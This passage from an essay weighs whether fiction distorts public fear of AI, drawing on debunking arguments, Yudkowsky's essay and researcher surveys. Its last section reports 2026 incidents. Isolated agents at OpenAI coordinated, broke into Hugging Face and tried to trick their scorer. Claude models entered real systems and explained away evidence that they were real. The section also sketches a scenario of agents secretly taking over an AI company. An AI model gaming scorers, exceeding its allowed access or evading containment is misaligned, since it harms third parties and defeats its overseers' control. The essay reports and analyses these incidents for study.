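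However, Hoes and Gilardi measured individual worries, and a survey of those can't rule out that dangers compete for attention in the press and in politics. A newspaper has one front page, and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hours. If politicians spent those hours on robot uprisings, they would have less time to discuss surveillance, even if every voter still cared about it. The Royal Society also warned of this kind of distraction in its report, where it said that governments could waste time and money regulating something that doesn't need it.

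These researchers also did not show people a film. Participants in the message test read campaign slogans, and those in the Zurich experiments read news. Headlines are meant to be believed, whereas people watch a two-hour film for entertainment. A film might therefore have less effect on what people believe but leave a more lasting picture of a robot. The complaint about distraction failed the closest available test, but these studies did not test it directly.

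No one has tested the complaint about evil machines. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator*, a film without AI, or a film in which an obedient machine causes a disaster by following a careless instruction. They could then ask everyone whether a machine that intends no harm could still be dangerous. If the *Terminator* group answered "no" more often than the group that watched the film without AI, that would be good evidence for Javorsky and Russell's complaint.

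### A wider range of stories

Most people who make the misdirection claim want more varied and more accurate stories about AI. The Royal Society suggests depicting AI with images other than human bodies, perhaps colonies of bees or ants, whose intelligence is spread across many individuals. It also recommends stories about the ordinary ways people use AI, a wider range of authors, and public discussions where people can question researchers. A member of the same project adds in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) that more varied stories could influence AI itself by feeding into the research and the data that developers use.

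The Future of Life Institute has paid for stories too. Its Worldbuilding Competition asked teams to imagine futures with friendly AI, and the institute also helped set up a contest for television scripts. One winning script is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally, until a rare murder disturbs them. Like the optimists' film schemes, these projects mostly encourage hope. Javorsky argues, sensibly, that people can't steer towards a good future without imagining one. But a story about a pleasant town with helpful AI does little to explain how a helpful machine could do terrible harm, which is the danger she says the Terminator hides.

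Cave and Dihal have written that stories about intelligent machines should broadly reflect what the technology can do. Hermann agrees about science communication but not about fiction, where a demand for accuracy would leave less room for metaphor. She thinks politicians, scientists and science communicators, not novelists, are responsible for informing the public.

Hermann also shows that the experts can make the same mistake. The Leverhulme Centre, which ran the workshops with the Royal Society, helped make *Ghost in the Machine*, a short documentary about whether machines could be conscious. Between the interviews, a child actor plays an AI that tries to trick a researcher into letting it out of its cage. Hermann thinks these scenes encourage the confusion that a documentary should clear up.

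Commercial pressure makes change harder. According to the Royal Society's report, studios choose films that resemble earlier successes. One successful film that broke the pattern could lead to others, and streaming services have made it easier for cheaper films to find an audience.

The report says that trying to control public narratives is "neither achievable nor desirable". Anyone who tried would first have to decide which danger the public ought to see, and Hermann and Russell would disagree about that.

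## Whether a fear learned from stories is irrational

The last step of the inflation claim is that the public fears AI more than the facts warrant. Whether this is true depends on how dangerous AI is. People often dismiss the danger without examining it, arguing that the fear must be irrational because it came from stories.

### The debunking argument

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it.

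1. People fear AI because of fiction.
2. Fiction is not a guide to real AI.
3. Therefore, people's fear of AI is unjustified.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) sets out the general pattern of a debunking argument. The first premise is that a belief has a particular cause, and the second is that this cause is "off track", or unconnected with whether the belief is true. The simplest example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin.

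Suppose a woman expects a train at 9.15 because she saw it on a timetable, then notices that the timetable is for another town. She has lost her reason to expect the train, but there may still be one at 9.15, so she should look up the right timetable.

If both premises are true, people who fear AI are in the same position. Their fear loses the support it seemed to get from fiction, but AI may still be dangerous, and they may not be too afraid of it. Someone whose fear is 7 out of 10 for no good reason might look into the facts and find that they warrant a 3 or a 9. So even if the debunking argument succeeds, it can't establish the last step of the inflation claim.

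The argument probably doesn't succeed for most people, because the evidence that films make anyone more afraid of AI is weak. Kahane also points out that an off-track influence in a belief's history isn't enough to discredit it. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, a film might get a teenager interested in AI, and ten years of study might then convince her that it is dangerous. The first premise would be true of her only if the film explained her belief so completely that her studies made no difference.

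People can also find good reasons for a belief after they come to hold it. Kahane's example is a suggestion that Karl Marx got his ideas about alienation from a painful skin disease. Even if he did, he may have later found good reasons for them, which a critic would have to answer. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", Bogert makes the mistake of dismissing a fear without answering the reasons for it when he tells Calvin that she has a Frankenstein complex, although she can explain exactly what worries her.

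A person may also collect reasons to fear AI only because they are already afraid, and it is hard to tell from outside whether the fear depends on those reasons. One rough test is whether reassuring news about AI ever makes the person less worried.

### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the second premise at length, even though he is pessimistic about AI and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains that when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people bring up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. People commit the fallacy when they draw conclusions about the real world from fiction. He first named it in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*.

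One of his objections is that novelists can't express uncertainty as forecasters can. He shows how absurd the attempt would look with a scene in which a hero boards an alien ship carrying a weapon that is 30 per cent likely to be a titanium sword and 20 per cent likely to be an iron crowbar. A novelist has to choose one weapon, and then hundreds of other details, without evidence for any of them.

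Yudkowsky also thinks that starting from a film skips most of the evidence needed to single out one possible future. Imagine 1,024 equally likely futures. Each bit of evidence halves the number that remain, so eight bits narrow them to four, and two more leave one. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one of the 1,024 without the eight bits needed to narrow them to four. Yudkowsky's own figure for *The Matrix* is 100 bits, which would make the guess far less justified than in this example.

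Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't think viewers believe the films. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. But when he asks people to suppose that someone builds a very smart AI, they ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet. He admits to making the same mistake. He once defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by saying the man was "crippled" because he had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

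In the essay, Yudkowsky gives good reasons not to treat films as evidence, but he says less about how much they distort people's judgement. On that question, he relies on his own conversations and on general findings about how easily people are influenced.

Yudkowsky therefore accepts the second premise and remains very worried about AI. He thinks *The Terminator* leads people to ask who would win a war with the machines when they should be asking what kinds of mind an AI might have. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) finds the same attitude among other serious writers on AI risk, who emphasise indifferent machines over hostile ones. It adds that some science fiction has greatly improved our understanding of those risks. That is consistent with the second premise, because a story can suggest a possibility for people to check. We can't learn from HAL's conflicting orders how often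 real computers go wrong, but they might prompt an engineer to check a real system for conflicting instructions.

Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, says that Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares, often resort to fairy tales, parables and science fiction to make their points. Yudkowsky's own rule allows such stories to illustrate an argument but not to support it.

### Friendly robots and films that "prove" safety

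The second premise applies to hopes as well. Asimov's Robbie is no more evidence that AI will be kind than *The Terminator* is evidence that it will be hostile. Kahane says that both sides of a dispute may have beliefs that can be debunked. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* comes close to saying this about AI. It describes people who expect a golden age and people who expect extermination as rival sects that both believe language models will soon have godlike powers. If both sides got their views from old science fiction, the rest of us should ignore both and admit that we don't know what AI will do. That isn't necessarily reassuring, because not knowing whether something is dangerous can be a good reason to avoid it.

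People also make the opposite inference, that something won't happen because it happens in films. The ambassador who called *Slaughterbots* "just science fiction" seems to have reasoned this way. But writers choose plots mainly because they are exciting, so a plot's appearance in a film is poor evidence that it will or won't happen. Films showed trips to the Moon long before anyone went there, but they have also shown time travel, which hasn't happened.

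A user of the forum Tildes expected this mistake from journalist Timothy B. Lee's article *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, but was pleased to find something subtler. Lee looks at the devices writers use to make stories coherent and asks how well they apply to real machine learning. This is fair, because a forecast may appeal to people for the same reasons a plot does. For example, one laboratory building one all-powerful machine is easier to imagine than thousands of companies using many imperfect ones. But the resemblance only shows which assumptions to check, and checking them requires evidence about machine learning.

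### Reasons that don't come from films

The main argument for taking AI risk seriously doesn't depend on fiction. Russell argues that a very capable machine could pursue a badly chosen goal. Developers can't write down everything they want from an AI, so they train it to score well on some measure, and it may learn to pursue something that only partly matches what they want. It might also resist being switched off, because it couldn't reach its goal if it were off.

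In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) go much further, arguing that sufficiently intelligent AIs would have persistent goals only loosely related to their training and would easily defeat humanity in a conflict. A reply in *Lawfare* argues that their conclusion depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. These are serious doubts, and none of them concerns where Yudkowsky and Soares got their ideas.

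Other critics also address the argument itself. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) evaluates three main objections from the popular media, which it calls the distraction argument, the argument from human frailty and the checkpoints for intervention argument. None of these objections is that the fear comes from fiction.

Marc Andreessen connects the fear to Frankenstein and Terminator, but he also argues against it on other grounds. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his case, nobody can test the claim that AI will destroy humanity, and the claim contradicts itself because it imagines a machine clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. The usual reply to the second point is that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. A roofer paid by the tile may know that the customer wants a dry house and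 still use too many tiles.

Researchers who worry about AI could still have got the worry from films and found the arguments later. Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019) offer some indirect evidence in *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for 18 popular fictional robots and found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications from 1973 to 2017. Most of the mentions were neutral or utopian, and philosophical papers mentioned the robots more often than technical ones did.

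Computing researchers don't seem to mention killer robots often in their papers, but this is weak evidence about what influenced them, since few people would cite a film that scared them as children. Many of the papers were also probably about designing robots, for which a friendly robot is a more useful example.

### What AI researchers worry about

Comparing the public's views with experts' views is one way to check whether the public is too afraid. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) expected the two groups to differ markedly but found that they agree surprisingly well about risks.

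The survey ran in June and July 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of the number contacted. They give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which seems to count everyone who started the survey. Respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77 per cent were at universities or research organisations.

The researchers answered some of the same questions that Britain's Office for National Statistics had asked the public in 2023. One question asked them to pick harms from a list, and the four that each group picked most often have little to do with the killer machines of *The Terminator*. Both groups had the same top three: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction.

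The two groups disagreed much more about the benefits.

| View | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI won't have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

This table is some evidence that the public is too negative about AI, but the difference may be mostly in how much people hope to gain from it. People can judge the dangers accurately and still doubt that they will share in the benefits, and some of them may be right. An AI researcher is more likely to gain from the technology than someone who answers phones for a bank.

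O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use came first, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and 4 per cent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI acts on human values and stays under human control. One researcher who worried about malicious use ruled out a rogue AI like HAL or Skynet.

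O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that risk gets. The figure shows that few researchers rank it first, but not how many consider it a serious danger, because the question covered only their top worry. Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't think so.

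Agreement with experts is an imperfect test of whether a fear is accurate. The public and experts can rank harms in the same order while one group fears all of them far more, and the inflation claim is about how much people fear. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make experts good at predicting its effects on elections or crime. Experts may also have an interest in the answer. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much.

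Researchers and the public may not have formed their opinions independently, since they read much of the same news and have seen many of the same films. If those sources are misleading, the two groups could agree and both be wrong.

The comparison also has more ordinary weaknesses. It sets researchers from around the world against the public of one country, although O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences when they checked the British researchers separately. People who answer a long survey about AI probably differ from those who ignore it. The researchers also answered two years before the events of summer 2026.

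### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. They reported their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

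About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them, and the investigators found none that alerted a human. But the agents rarely seemed interested in deceiving people, and most of their deception was aimed at the scorer and automated security checks.

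The investigators had to rely heavily on AI to read the huge number of records, and they warn that it made mistakes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted in the report any redactions that were important to their conclusions.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake meant that they did. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had shown recklessness and "biased reasoning", because they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. One model stopped after it identified its target as real, but when Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually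 carried on.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done. It was judging its own product, and it has since agreed to let METR investigate independently.

These incidents support the fear that capable machines will pursue a goal in harmful ways that nobody intended, and the fear that developers will fail to contain such machines. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The incidents don't support the fear of a resentful machine that wants revenge on its makers, because the agents were trying to pass tests that people had set them.

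The cooperation among OpenAI's agents is the detail that most resembles a revolt. Some risked failing their own tasks to help what they called the "collective". In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, an AI analysis found that 21 mentioned helping their peers or something similar, while 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it. But helping other agents doesn't imply hostility to people. The cooperation may also simply be a result of training. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, though nobody has established whether that training caused the behaviour.

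Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she says that compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In her scenario, agents secretly establish themselves inside an AI company, recruit later models and gradually gain control of the company's work. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. Her forecast depends on agents becoming much more ambitious and secretive than they were in July. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. Both could be right, since neither account requires the agents to feel resentment.

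The incidents make it harder to dismiss loss of control as "science fiction", as Jensen Huang did in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. But they can't show how likely a catastrophe is. They happened during tests, with some of the usual safeguards off, and people eventually stopped the attack. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 30 per cent could both accept everything in the two reports.

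The incidents also don't justify everyone who was already afraid. Suppose a man has feared AI since he saw *The Terminator* in 1984 and has never heard of Hugging Face. Events have proved him partly right, but his reasons are no better than before. If he reads the METR report and its findings become his reason for being afraid, the first premise of the debunking argument no longer applies to him. He should then fear machines that break the rules to pass a test, as the report describes, rather than machines that try to kill everyone, as Skynet did.
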